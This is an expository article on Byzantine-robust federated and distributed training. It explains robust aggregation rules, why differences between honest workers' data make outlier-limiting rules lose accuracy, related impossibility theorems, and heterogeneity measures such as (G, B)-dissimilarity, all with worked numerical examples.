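# Why differences in workers' data limit Byzantine-robust training

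## Distributed training when some workers may lie

Distributed training uses many computers to train one machine-learning model. Each computer, or worker, uses its own data to propose a change to the model, and a central server combines the proposals into a single update. In federated learning, the data never leave the worker, and the server receives only the proposals. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) gives mobile apps and healthcare as uses of federated learning.

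Byzantine-robust training aims to keep the model accurate when some workers send false proposals. Usually, the server replaces its plain average of the proposals with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. This works best when the honest workers hold similar data, because their proposals then lie close together and a false one stands out. When their data differ, their proposals differ too, and the rule will also limit the influence of some honest proposals. Much of the recent theory concerns how much this reduces accuracy and when training can avoid the loss.

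### One round of training

A model's parameters are a long list of numbers, written θ. Worker i has a loss Lᵢ(θ), which measures how badly the model performs on that worker's data. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe the standard arrangement, with one server and n workers in synchronous rounds. The server sends the current θ to every worker. Each worker computes a gradient at θ, usually on a small random sample of its data (a mini-batch), and sends it back. The server averages the n vectors and moves the model:

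new θ = old θ − γ × (average of the n gradients)

Here γ is the learning rate, a small positive number. Then the next round begins. If a worker sends nothing, the server treats its vector as zero, so silence needs no separate treatment. Training takes many rounds. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) used 800 for a model that reads handwritten digits and 2,000 for one that classifies small photographs.

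### What one false vector can do

Even one bad worker can make a plain average equal any vector U, as Blanchard and colleagues proved. If there are n workers, the bad one sends n × U minus the sum of all the other workers' vectors, and the average is then exactly U.

Suppose five workers train a model with a single parameter. Four honest workers send 1, 2, 3 and 10, whose average is 4. If the fifth sends 84, the server's average is 20. If it sends −36, the average is −4, and the server takes a step of the right length in the wrong direction. In the same way, one lying worker can shift any weighted average by any amount if every worker has a fixed, non-zero weight.

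This attack requires knowing what the other workers sent. The theory assumes the attacker has that knowledge and can coordinate several workers, because a guarantee against the best-informed attacker also covers weaker ones. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that even false vectors with moderate values, which are hard to detect, can do significant damage.

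A Byzantine worker is one that may send anything. The term comes from a 1982 paper on distributed computing by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease. The cause need not be malice. Yin and colleagues list crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable communication channels, and Pillutla and colleagues add corrupted data. Liu (2021) explains in *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* that the results apply so widely because the definition assumes nothing about how a faulty machine behaves.

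In this setting, at most f of the n workers are Byzantine, where f is less than half of n, and the same workers stay Byzantine throughout training. The server is trustworthy and knows f, but it doesn't know which workers are Byzantine and has no clean data of its own to check suspicious gradients against.

### What training should minimize

Without Byzantine workers, the natural goal is to minimize the average of all n losses. That goal makes little sense when some workers are Byzantine because, as Liu notes, the rest of the system may never receive any information about a faulty machine's true loss. Researchers therefore try to minimize the honest loss, the average of Lᵢ(θ) over the honest workers only.

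Every honest worker has equal weight in this average, including one whose data differ from all the others'. A server that excludes such a worker is minimizing a different objective from the honest loss, even though the exclusion can seem reasonable given the information available to the server.

If the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, its gradient is zero only at a lowest point, and following the gradient downhill leads there. The losses of neural networks are not convex and can have many separate valleys. Allouah and colleagues note that finding the lowest point of a non-convex function is NP-hard in general, so researchers do not expect an efficient method that always succeeds. The usual goal is instead to find a stationary point, a model at which the gradient of the honest loss is zero. The error of a trained model is then the squared length of that gradient. A stationary point can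 be a poor valley or a saddle, but researchers can prove guarantees about reaching one. When honest workers' data differ and some workers lie, even this error generally has a floor above zero.

### Rules that replace the average

A robust aggregation rule takes the n received vectors and returns one vector that should be close to the honest average. Five such rules appear often in the literature. They are easiest to compare on the numbers above (1, 2, 3, 10 and 84, with f = 1), where the honest average is 4 and the plain average is 20.

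The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each entry of the vectors separately, which gives 3 here. The trimmed mean, which Yin and colleagues analysed alongside it, also works entry by entry. In the version used here, the server drops the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest. It drops the honest 1 along with the false 84, and the average of the remaining 2, 3 and 10 is 5.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the received vectors. For single numbers it is the median, so it returns 3 again. In more dimensions it can differ from the coordinate-wise median. For the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), while the geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which is also the average. Pillutla and colleagues brought the geometric median to federated learning because it withstands arbitrary corruption of less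 than half of the total weight.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, scores each received vector by summing its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest others, then returns the vector with the lowest score unchanged. In this example, each score uses the two nearest numbers. The number 2 is at distance 1 from both of its neighbours and scores 2, while 1 and 3 score 5 each, so Krum returns 2. Allouah and colleagues analyse a variant that ignores the f furthest vectors instead of f + 1. That variant uses three neighbours here and returns 3, so it matters which version a result is about.

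Centered clipping comes from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. The server starts from a guess v, normally the previous round's output, and caps how far any one vector can pull it. With received vectors xᵢ and a clipping radius τ, one step is

new v = v + (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖)

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Suppose v = 2 and τ = 3. The five differences from v are −1, 0, 1, 8 and 82, and clipping cuts the last two to 3. Their average is then 1.2, and the output is 3.2. The choice of radius matters: with τ = 100 nothing is clipped, and the rule returns the plain average of 20.

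### Noise and heterogeneity

In the example, the honest workers sent 1, 2, 3 and 10. Honest numbers might spread out like this for two reasons, and more computation removes only one of them.

The first is stochastic noise. A worker that computes its gradient on a mini-batch gets a slightly different result for each random sample, even when the model and the worker's data stay the same. The variance of this noise is σ². Averaging over a mini-batch divides the typical deviation by the square root of the batch size, so going from 1 example to 64 cuts the deviation to an eighth.

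Worker momentum reduces noise without larger batches. Each worker keeps a running average mᵢ of its own gradients gᵢ and sends that instead of the latest gradient:

new mᵢ = β × old mᵢ + (1 − β) × gᵢ

The number β lies between 0 and 1, and with β = 0.9 momentum is roughly an average of the last ten gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues show that momentum reduces the variance of honest messages to about 1 − β times its original value, because the random errors of different rounds largely cancel. The older gradients were computed on slightly earlier versions of the model, so the method relies on the model changing slowly.

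The second reason is heterogeneity, a difference between the workers' data distributions. Suppose one worker's gradients scatter around 2 and another's around 10. Larger batches and momentum reduce the scatter, so each worker reports a value closer to its own true gradient, but the true gradients are still 8 apart.

The companion paper *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) makes this point. When workers draw on identical data with a batch size of 1, their gradients can differ widely, and a larger batch fixes this. When each worker holds different classes of data, a larger batch does not make their gradients any more alike, and momentum does not remove the difference either.

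The average of the honest workers' true gradients is exactly the gradient of the honest loss, however far apart those gradients are, so differences in the workers' data do not harm a plain average of honest workers. They become a problem once the server has to give up plain averaging because some workers may be lying.

### What different data look like

A children's hospital, a cancer centre and a rural clinic might train a diagnostic model together without sharing records. Their patients differ in age and illness, and their scanners may differ too, so each site computes a different update to the same model. Blanchard and colleagues (2017) listed biases in how data are distributed among machines, along with stalled processes, as possible causes of Byzantine failure. By that standard the children's hospital might count as faulty, even though it is a legitimate participant whose data have full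 weight in the honest loss.

Experiments often use more extreme differences between workers' data. In their bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues use MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. They sort the training images by digit and cut the sorted list into equal parts, one for each honest worker. With 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, each of the 20 honest workers holds images of little more than a single digit. An honest worker that has only sevens computes a gradient that pushes the model towards answering "seven" for every image.

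To test cases between identical data and one digit per worker, experimenters usually vary the parameter α of the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over ways of dividing a whole into shares. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, draw a random mix of classes for each worker from this distribution and fill the worker's dataset to match. Every worker gets the same mix as α grows without limit, while an α approaching 0 gives each worker a single class chosen at random.

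With ten equally common classes, each given the parameter α, two images drawn at random from one worker's mix show the same class with probability (α + 1)/(10α + 1). That is 55% at α = 0.1, 18% at α = 1 and 11% at α = 10, compared with 10% if all workers had identical mixes. Allouah and colleagues label these three values of α extreme, moderate and low heterogeneity in their tests with 17 workers.

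Values of α from different papers aren't always directly comparable, because the papers split data among workers in different ways. Hsu and colleagues divide α equally among the classes, so with ten classes their α = 1 corresponds to 0.1 in the calculation above. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) divides each class among the workers instead of drawing a mix of classes for each worker. With that method, α = 0.05 leaves each worker with only two or three classes. Papers also vary in how they describe the degree of difference, and *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) describes α = 0.5 as severe.

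A Dirichlet split captures only part of how data differ between real institutions. *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) uses one with α = 0.5 to imitate the skew of real medical data. The split changes how many images of each class a worker has, but every worker's images of a given class still come from the same pool, so it does not reproduce differences between scanners.

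An experiment can separate the effects of gradient noise and data heterogeneity by varying the batch size and α. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, did so on MNIST with 17 workers, all honest, while the server used robust rules such as Krum and the trimmed mean. Their baseline was plain averaging with momentum. With very noisy gradients and similar data (batch size 1, α = 10), the robust rules did much worse than the baseline without momentum, but about as well once the workers added it. With little noise and very different data (batch size 64, α = 0.1), momentum made almost no difference, and a clear gap to the baseline remained. With both heavy noise and very different data, momentum reduced the error but again left a gap.

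## Why a server cannot tell an unusual honest worker from a liar

When workers held very different data, momentum and larger batches still left a gap between the robust rules and plain averaging. No rule can close this gap in general. Karimireddy and colleagues explain why by imagining a worker whose update looks "weird". The server cannot tell whether the worker is malicious, in which case the update should be ignored, or honest with unusual data, in which case the update is valuable because the other workers have no similar data.

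### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The server does not know which workers are honest. It knows only that at most f of them are Byzantine.
2. Everything the server learns about a worker comes from the messages that worker sends.
3. The goal is to minimize the honest loss, in which every honest worker has equal weight.
4. A Byzantine worker can send exactly what an honest worker with different data would send.

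The server can receive the same messages in two situations where different workers are honest. It must produce the same model in both, because the messages are the only information it has. But the honest loss is minimized by a different model in each situation, so no single model can be the best in both.

### Ten workers, two of them possibly lying

Suppose ten workers train a model with a single parameter x, and up to two of them are Byzantine. Each worker has the loss (x − a)²/2, where a is the value of x that best fits its data. Workers 1 and 2 act as if a = 8, and workers 3 to 10 act as if a = 0. The gradient of this loss is x − a, so the server receives x − 8 from workers 1 and 2 and x from each of the others.

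The average of such losses is lowest at the average of their a values. If workers 9 and 10 are lying, the honest workers are 1 to 8. Two of them have a = 8 and six have a = 0, so the best model is 2. If workers 1 and 2 are lying, the honest workers are 3 to 10, and the best model is 0.

Training starts from the same x in both cases, so the workers send the same messages in the first round and the server makes the same update. The second round therefore also starts from the same x in both cases. The same reasoning applies to every later round, so the final model is the same.

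The two best models are 2 apart, so any output is at least 1 away from one of them. The honest loss is d²/2 above its lowest value at a distance d from its minimum. The excess loss is therefore at least 0.5 in one of the two cases, whatever the server does.

| Final model | What produces it | Excess loss if 9 and 10 lie | Excess loss if 1 and 2 lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Median, trimmed mean or Krum | 2 | 0 |
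| 1 | Choosing the midpoint | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.6 | Plain average of all ten | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| 2 | Average of workers 1 to 8 | 0 | 2 |

The three robust rules all end at 0 because they ignore the two gradients that differ from the other eight. That answer is right if workers 1 and 2 are lying, but badly wrong if they are honest. The plain average has a smaller worst case in this table only because these liars behave like honest workers. If they sent different gradients, they could move the average anywhere.

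The attack on plain averaging in the previous section required a liar to know every other worker's vector. Here a liar only has to pick a value of a and then follow the training procedure faithfully.

Other lies do more damage. Suppose workers 9 and 10 act as if a = −8 instead of 0. If workers 9 and 10 are the liars, the best model is still 2. If workers 1 and 2 are the liars, the honest workers are 3 to 10, and the best model is −2. These two models are 4 apart, so any output is at least 2 away from one of them, and in that case its excess loss is at least 2.

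### General impossibility results

Su and Vaidya (2015) gave an early proof of this kind in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*. Liu credits them with formally posing the problem of minimizing a sum of convex losses when some participants are Byzantine. Their system has no server. Agents communicate directly, and all the honest ones must agree on the same number.

In the proof, one agent has the loss (x + 1)², another has (x − 1)², and all the others have losses lowest at 0. If the agent with its minimum at 1 is faulty, the best answer for the rest lies between −1 and 0. If the agent with its minimum at −1 is faulty, the best answer lies between 0 and 1. The faulty agent follows the algorithm correctly in both cases, so the agents in the middle cannot tell them apart. They have to output 0, the only number in both ranges, but it is not the best answer in either case. With four agents the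 best answers are −1/3 and 1/3, and with a hundred they are −1/99 and 1/99. The two answers get closer as the faulty agent makes up less of the group, but they never become equal. Su and Vaidya conclude that no algorithm can always minimize the honest loss if even one agent may be faulty.

Karimireddy and colleagues put a size on the error. Their Theorem III states that for any optimization algorithm there are n loss functions, at least n − f of them belonging to honest workers, for which

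expected squared gradient of the honest loss at the output ≥ constant × (f/n) × G²

Here G² is an upper bound, at every model, on the variance of the honest workers' true gradients. A similar bound holds for the excess loss. The loss functions in the theorem are convex, so the error does not come from the difficulty of training neural networks.

Karimireddy and colleagues compare a situation in which all n workers are honest with one in which f of them are lying. In the original example, where eight workers are at 0, the best model is 1.6 if all ten workers are honest and 0 if workers 1 and 2 are lying. The server cannot tell these cases apart, so any output it returns is at least 0.8 away from one of the two answers. The mere possibility of lying can therefore cause error, since a server that returns 0 as a precaution is off by 1.6 when nobody lies.

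### Why more computation does not help

Theorem III holds no matter how many gradients the workers compute or how long the algorithm runs. In the proof, the algorithm receives all n loss functions in full, so it has nothing to estimate. In the ten-worker example, the server could have every exact value of a and still be unable to determine which eight to average.

*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi and Peng, 2025) divides the final error into two parts. The optimization error shrinks towards zero as the workers compute more gradients, but the Byzantine error remains when honest workers hold different data.

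Random choices do not help either. A server might pick a random subset of workers in each round, for example, so that its final model is partly a matter of chance. The messages are the same in both situations, so the probabilities of the possible outputs are the same too. For any particular output x in the ten-worker example, the average of the two excess losses is

½ × [(x − 2)²/2 + x²/2] = ½ × [(x − 1)² + 1]

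This is never less than 0.5, whatever the server outputs, so it is also at least 0.5 on average when the server chooses its output at random. The expected excess loss must therefore be at least 0.5 in at least one of the two situations. A server that tosses a coin between 0 and 2 does worse, with an expected excess loss of 1 in both.

Keeping the server's random choices secret makes no difference. Secrecy can help against an attacker who adapts to those choices, but the liars in this argument do not adapt.

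### The link to agreeing on an average

In *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) found similar limits for training without a trusted server, where machines called nodes exchange messages directly. In this setting, a Byzantine node can send different messages to different nodes, and messages can arrive after long delays.

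They related this to a simpler problem they call averaging agreement. Each node starts with a vector. The honest nodes must finish with nearly identical vectors whose average is close to the average of their starting vectors. The permitted error is a number C times the largest distance between any two honest starting vectors, so a smaller C means a better method.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that the two problems are equivalent, meaning that a method for one yields a method for the other with essentially the same C. To train a model, the nodes in each round run the agreement method on their gradients, take a step, and then run the method again on their models to keep them from drifting apart. At the end of training, the length of the honest loss's gradient is at most about C times the largest difference between two honest nodes' true gradients at the same model.

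To show the other direction, they give each node the loss ½‖θ − v‖², where v is its starting vector. The average of the honest losses is lowest at the average of the honest vectors, so a method that trains well on these losses also finds that average. The ten-worker example uses the one-dimensional version of these losses, so training on them amounts to averaging the honest values of a.

Any limit on agreement therefore also limits training. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that, in synchronous rounds, no method can achieve a C smaller than f divided by the number of honest nodes. For two liars and eight honest workers, that is ¼. When the example's workers are at 8, 0 and −8, the honest values differ by at most 8, whichever pair is lying. The limit is ¼ × 8 = 2, the same unavoidable distance as before.

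The equivalence also holds with a trusted server. The server sends every worker the same model, so the workers no longer need to bring their models together, but the server still lacks the information to choose whose vectors to average. The equivalence requires some difference between honest workers' data. For identical data, El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a simpler method that can make the final gradient as small as desired.

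### Watching workers over time

A server could record each worker's gradients and look for suspicious patterns. This can work when honest workers all hold the same data. An honest worker's deviations are then random noise that averages out over many rounds, while those of a liar who keeps pushing the model in one direction do not. Karimireddy and colleagues cite several methods that use past gradients in this way.

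When workers' data differ, an honest worker with unusual data can also deviate consistently from the majority. In the ten-worker example, the gradients of workers 1 and 2 differ from the majority's by 8 in every round, whether or not those workers are honest. More rounds give the server stronger evidence that the gradients differ, but no evidence about why.

A server that records each worker's gradients over many rounds can still catch careless liars. If no single loss function could have produced all of a worker's gradients, the server has reason to suspect that worker. The liars in the example avoid suspicion by choosing a loss function at the start and keeping to it.

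### Inspecting workers' losses

If the server asked each worker for its whole loss function instead of one gradient at a time, it still could not tell which workers are honest. Lying would be harder, because a liar would have to commit to one function in advance. But the impossibility proof in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) already assumes that the server knows every worker's loss function, including the functions that the liars claim to have.

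Liu and colleagues' proof covers only deterministic algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input, whereas Theorem III also covers randomized ones. They measure error as the distance from the best model rather than as the excess loss, because multiplying every loss by ten makes the excess loss ten times larger without moving the best model. They also state the condition for exact minimization, which is a form of redundancy among the workers' losses.

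Another approach is to distrust workers on whose data the model performs badly. At x = 0 in the original example, workers 1 and 2 each report a loss of 32, and the others report 0. If workers 1 and 2 are honest, this test excludes the two workers whose data the model fits worst. El-Mhamdi and colleagues make a similar criticism of MOZI, an earlier decentralized method that rejects models with a high loss. A node can measure loss only on its own data, and that loss may be a poor estimate of the average over all honest nodes.

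Even with access to the raw training data, the server could not tell an unusual honest worker from a liar who could invent data. It would need an independent way to check the data, such as a trusted dataset of its own. The impossibility argument would then no longer apply as it stands, because it depends on the assumption that the server learns about workers only from their messages.

### Dropping outliers and accepting the loss

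A server could ignore unusual workers and accept that some of them may be honest. This policy is workable, but it changes the goal of training. In the original example, suppose workers 1 and 2, who have unusual data, are honest and the server returns 0 instead of 2. The loss of each of those two workers rises from 18 to 32, while the loss of each of the other six honest workers falls from 2 to 0. The average honest loss rises by 2. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that their own methods may discard minorities whose views differ greatly from the rest.

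Su and Vaidya made this compromise precise. They require the output to minimize some weighted average of the honest losses, where the weights can be unequal and some can be zero. They proved that, with h honest agents, at most h − f can be guaranteed a positive weight, and they gave algorithms that reach this limit when fewer than a third of the agents are Byzantine.

With eight honest workers and f = 2, the limit is six, as the ten-worker example shows. If workers 1 and 2 are lying, every honest loss is lowest at 0, so every weighted average of those losses is also lowest there and the server must return 0. The server cannot tell this case from one in which workers 1 and 2 are honest, so it must return 0 in both. But if they are honest, 0 minimizes only the weighted averages that give them no weight, which leaves six workers. The midpoint, 1, has the smallest worst-case loss under the original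 goal but does not meet the new one.

A server could also minimize expected loss instead of guarding against the worst case. If it assigns a 90% probability to workers 1 and 2 being honest and 10% to their lying, the model with the lowest expected loss is 1.8. The excess loss is 0.02 if they are honest and 1.62 if they are lying. This approach is reasonable when the probabilities are well founded, but they are hard to justify against an attacker who can choose which workers to corrupt after learning the server's decision rule.

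### Giving each worker its own model

Much of the conflict comes from requiring one model to serve every worker. In personalized federated learning, each worker keeps its own model, with a penalty for moving away from a shared one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that their framework includes a version of this setup, so the impossibility argument still applies to the shared model.

Suppose each worker in the original example chooses its own model y to minimize (y − a)²/2 + λ(y − θ)²/2, where θ is the shared model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Once the worker has chosen its best y, what remains is

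λ/(1 + λ) × (θ − a)²/2

This is the original loss multiplied by a constant. The best shared model is still 2 or 0, depending on who is lying, and the server still cannot tell which. However, choosing the wrong one does less damage. With λ = 1, every excess loss in the table is halved. As λ approaches zero, the damage disappears, but so does any benefit from training together, because each worker then relies only on its own data.

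### Limiting how different an honest worker can be

The four premises don't limit how unusual an honest worker can be. If workers 1 and 2 act as if a = 8,000, the best model is either 2,000 or 0, and any output is at least 1,000 away from one of them. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) identify heterogeneity as the key reason for the impossibility and argue that no meaningful guarantee is possible unless heterogeneity is bounded.

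A known bound on how much honest workers' values can differ limits the lies a server could mistake for honest reports. Suppose the server knows that honest values of a never differ by more than 1. If eight workers report 0 and two report 8, the two must be lying, since at least six of the eight are honest. To avoid detection, the liars would have to report a value no greater than 1. With a = 1, the best model is 0.25 if workers 1 and 2 are honest and 0 if they are lying, so the unavoidable distance falls from 1 to 0.125. If the server knows that all honest losses are identical, any worker that disagrees with the majority must be lying, and the unavoidable error is zero.

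## Measuring how much honest workers differ

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) point out in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* that every general guarantee has to assume a limit on how much honest workers can differ, because without one a dishonest worker can move the result any distance.

In the ten-worker example, the limit applied to the values of *a*. Most models have no such value, so researchers compare the workers' gradients instead. They do this in several ways, and two workers can differ without limit by one measure and not at all by another.

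### One limit for every model

The oldest condition is the one in Theorem III, where G² limits the variance of the honest gradients at every model θ. Written out, with the variance as the average squared distance from the mean, it is

(1/h) × Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L(θ)‖² ≤ G²

Here h is the number of honest workers, the sum runs over those workers, and ∇L(θ) is the gradient of the honest loss.

In the ten-worker example with workers 1 to 8 honest, two of the honest workers have the gradient x − 8 and six have the gradient x, so their mean gradient is x − 2. The deviations from the mean are −6 for two workers and 2 for six, so the variance is (2 × 36 + 6 × 4)/8 = 12. The variance is the same at every x because all the losses have the same curvature (the rate at which the gradient changes as the model moves), so moving the model changes every gradient by the same amount.

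El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure how much honest workers differ by K, the largest difference between any two honest workers' gradients at the same model. In the example, K is 8. The variance is at most K²/2, and K is at most √(2h) times G, so K is finite exactly when G is.

However, K depends only on the two workers that differ most. Suppose 99 of 100 honest workers have a = 0 and one has a = 8. Then K is 8, but the variance is only 0.63. A guarantee stated in terms of K is no better for this group than for one split evenly between 0 and 8.

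### Two workers that no uniform limit covers

In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues show that a uniform limit fails even for least-squares regression, one of the simplest learning tasks. Their example has two honest workers, no liars and a model with one parameter, θ. Each worker holds one input and its label, and the worker's loss is ½(θ × input − label)².

The first worker holds the data point (1, 0), so its loss is θ²/2 and its gradient is θ. The second holds (0, 1). Its input is zero, so the model predicts zero for every θ, which makes the loss always ½ and the gradient always 0.

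The mean gradient is θ/2, and each worker's gradient is θ/2 away from it, so the variance is θ²/4. That is 25 at θ = 10 and 250,000 at θ = 1,000. No constant G² bounds the variance at every θ. No constant K exists either, because the distance between the two gradients is |θ|, which also grows without limit.

Considering only models within some range bounds the variance. For θ between −100 and 100, it is at most 2,500. But a proof would then have to show that training stays in that range, and the guarantee would depend on the variance at the range's edges, which training may never reach.

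Allouah and colleagues trained a linear regression model with seven honest workers, each holding a single data point, and three Byzantine workers. Training with a robust rule worked under all four attacks they tried. Theory that assumes a uniform limit on how much honest workers differ could not explain this result.

### Letting the difference grow with the gradient

The condition that Allouah and colleagues use instead comes from research on distributed training without liars. Under (G, B)-dissimilarity, the variance may grow with the gradient of the honest loss:

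(1/h) × Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² × ‖∇L(θ)‖²

Setting B = 0 gives the uniform limit again. For the two least-squares workers, the gradient of the honest loss is θ/2. Its square, θ²/4, equals the variance, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

Large differences do less harm where the honest gradient is also large. The squared error of a robust rule is at most κ times the variance of the honest gradients, where κ depends on the rule and on f/n. The part of the error that comes from B is therefore at most √κ × B times the size of the honest gradient. If κB² is less than 1, this part alone cannot turn the server's step uphill. The part that comes from G does not shrink as training approaches a solution, so it can eventually exceed the gradient.

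The condition still excludes some problems, because it requires the variance to be at most G² wherever the honest gradient is zero. Suppose two workers have the losses θ²/2 and −θ²/2. Their gradients, θ and −θ, average to zero at every model, but the variance grows as θ², so no choice of G and B satisfies the condition. The second loss is not convex, and neither are the losses of neural networks, so the condition has to be assumed for them.

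When G = 0, only the B term is left. The variance must then be zero wherever the honest gradient is zero, so every honest worker's gradient is zero there too. The workers' gradients can still differ widely at other models. This happens under interpolation, where one model minimizes every honest loss, and it makes exact convergence possible if there are few enough liars. The two least-squares workers are an example, even though they break every uniform limit. θ = 0 minimizes the first loss and every θ minimizes the second, so θ = 0 minimizes both.

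Another measure is the variance of the honest workers' gradients only at θ*, the model that minimizes the honest loss. The honest gradient is zero there, so the variance is the mean squared length of the workers' own gradients. It is finite for any problem that has an optimum, so requiring it to be finite excludes almost no problems. On its own, it does not limit the variance at other models, so a proof that uses it needs further assumptions about the shape of the losses.

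| Measure | Ten-worker example, workers 1 to 8 honest | Two least-squares workers |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform variance | G² = 12 | No limit exists |
| Largest pairwise gap | K = 8 | No limit exists |
| (G, B)-dissimilarity | G² = 12, B = 0 | G = 0, B = 1 |
| B only | Fails | B = 1 |
| Variance at the optimum | 12 | 0 |

### What determines G and B

Quadratic losses show what the two numbers measure. Suppose worker i has the loss cᵢ(θ − aᵢ)²/2, which has its minimum at aᵢ and curvature cᵢ.

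If all the curvatures equal c, the variance is c² times the variance of the aᵢ, and B is zero. If all the minima coincide, G is zero, and B is the standard deviation of the curvatures divided by their mean. So G reflects how far apart the workers' minima are, and B reflects how much their curvatures differ. Multiplying every loss by ten multiplies G² by 100 but leaves B unchanged.

Proposition 1 of Allouah and colleagues gives values of G and B for a much larger class of problems. It assumes that every honest loss is convex and that no honest loss has a curvature above L_max. It also assumes that the squared gradient of the honest loss is always at least 2μ times the excess loss, for some positive μ. For a quadratic loss, μ is the smallest curvature in any direction that is not completely flat. Under these assumptions, (G, B)-dissimilarity holds with

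G² = 2 × (mean squared length of the workers' gradients at θ*)

B² = 2L_max/μ − 1

The proof takes four steps:

1. The variance equals the mean squared length of the workers' gradients minus the squared length of the honest gradient.
2. Each worker's gradient is its gradient at θ* plus the change between θ* and θ. Its squared length is at most twice the sum of the squared lengths of these two parts.
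3. Because the losses are convex and their curvature is limited, the mean squared change is at most 2L_max times the excess honest loss.
4. The excess loss is at most the squared honest gradient divided by 2μ. The mean squared change is therefore at most L_max/μ times the squared honest gradient.

Step 2 doubles both parts, which gives the factor of 2 in each formula, and the subtraction in step 1 gives the −1.

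The formula for G² gives at most twice the smallest possible value. At θ* the B term is zero, so G² must be at least the variance there, and the formula gives exactly twice that variance.

G² sometimes has to be larger than this minimum. Suppose two honest workers have the gradients 3θ − 3 and θ + 3. The honest gradient is their average, 2θ, so the optimum is θ = 0, where the variance is 9. But no B works with G² = 9, because as θ falls below 0, the variance at first rises faster than any multiple of the squared honest gradient.

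Many other pairs work, including G² = 12 with B² = 1, G² = 18 with B² = ½, and G² = 36 with B² = ⅓. A problem therefore has no single correct G and B, and a smaller value of one can require a larger value of the other. Proposition 1 gives G² = 18 and B² = 2 here, although B² = ½ is enough when G² = 18.

The formula for B² can give a value that is much too large, because the ratio L_max/μ depends on the shape of the losses as well as on the differences between workers. Suppose all honest workers hold identical data, and the loss they share has 100 times as much curvature in its most curved direction as in its least curved. G and B could then both be zero, but the formula gives B² = 199.

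Gaucher and colleagues give a bound that does depend on those differences. It uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes a loss's curvature in every direction. Suppose the Hessians of any two honest workers differ by at most Δ at every model. As the model moves away from θ*, the difference between two workers' gradients can then change by at most Δ per unit of distance. If the honest loss also has a curvature of at least μ in every direction, this distance is at most the length of the honest gradient divided by μ. For convex losses, the result is the same G² as in Proposition 1, with

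B² = 2Δ²/μ²

For identical workers, Δ and B are both zero. The Hessian bound is generally smaller than the one from Proposition 1 only when Δ is less than roughly √(L_max × μ). For the two least-squares workers, whose curvatures are 1 and 0, Δ is 1 and μ is ½, so the Hessian bound gives B² = 8 and Proposition 1 gives 3. The smallest possible value is 1.

Gaucher and colleagues also show that if every worker draws m samples from the same distribution, Δ shrinks roughly as 1/√m, so the bound on B² shrinks as 1/m. If the workers' distributions have different curvature, more samples do not remove that difference.

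### Deriving the difference from a regression model

Proofs usually treat G and B as given constants. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) derives them from a statistical model of the data. In the linear case, each honest worker has its own true parameters, and its labels are a linear function of the inputs plus random noise. In every round, the worker draws τ fresh samples and computes the gradient of its squared error on them.

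Toso and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the variance of these gradients averaged over training has the (G, B) form. Up to constant factors, G² is the mean squared distance between two workers' true parameters plus a sampling error. The sampling error grows with the label noise and the number of parameters and shrinks as 1/τ. B² also shrinks as 1/τ, up to a logarithmic factor. Larger batches therefore reduce B and the sampling error in G², but not the differences between workers' true parameters.

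This result, unlike the conditions above, is about gradients computed on samples. In the linear model, sampling is the only source of B. Suppose there is one input, with mean square 1 for every worker. A worker's true gradient is then 2 × (θ − its true parameter), so the gap between two workers' true gradients is the same at every θ, as in the ten-worker example. In a small batch, the mean square might be 1.1 for one worker and 0.9 for another. Ignoring label noise, their gradients then change by 2.2 and 1.8 for each unit that θ moves, and the gap between them changes by 0.4. Larger batches bring both mean squares closer to 1.

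The convergence proof of Allouah and colleagues requires κB² < 1. Toso and colleagues replace this condition with a minimum batch size, which increases with κ. With large enough batches, their guarantee holds as long as fewer than half of the workers are liars. This might seem to contradict another result of Allouah and colleagues, that no algorithm can give a guarantee once the fraction of liars, f/n, reaches 1/(2 + B²).

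The two results are consistent because they cover different problems. Allouah and colleagues prove their limit using workers whose losses differ in curvature. Toso and colleagues assume isotropic data, meaning every worker's inputs are uncorrelated and have a mean square of 1 in every direction. All the true losses therefore have the same curvature, and only sampling contributes to B. As B approaches zero, 1/(2 + B²) approaches one half.

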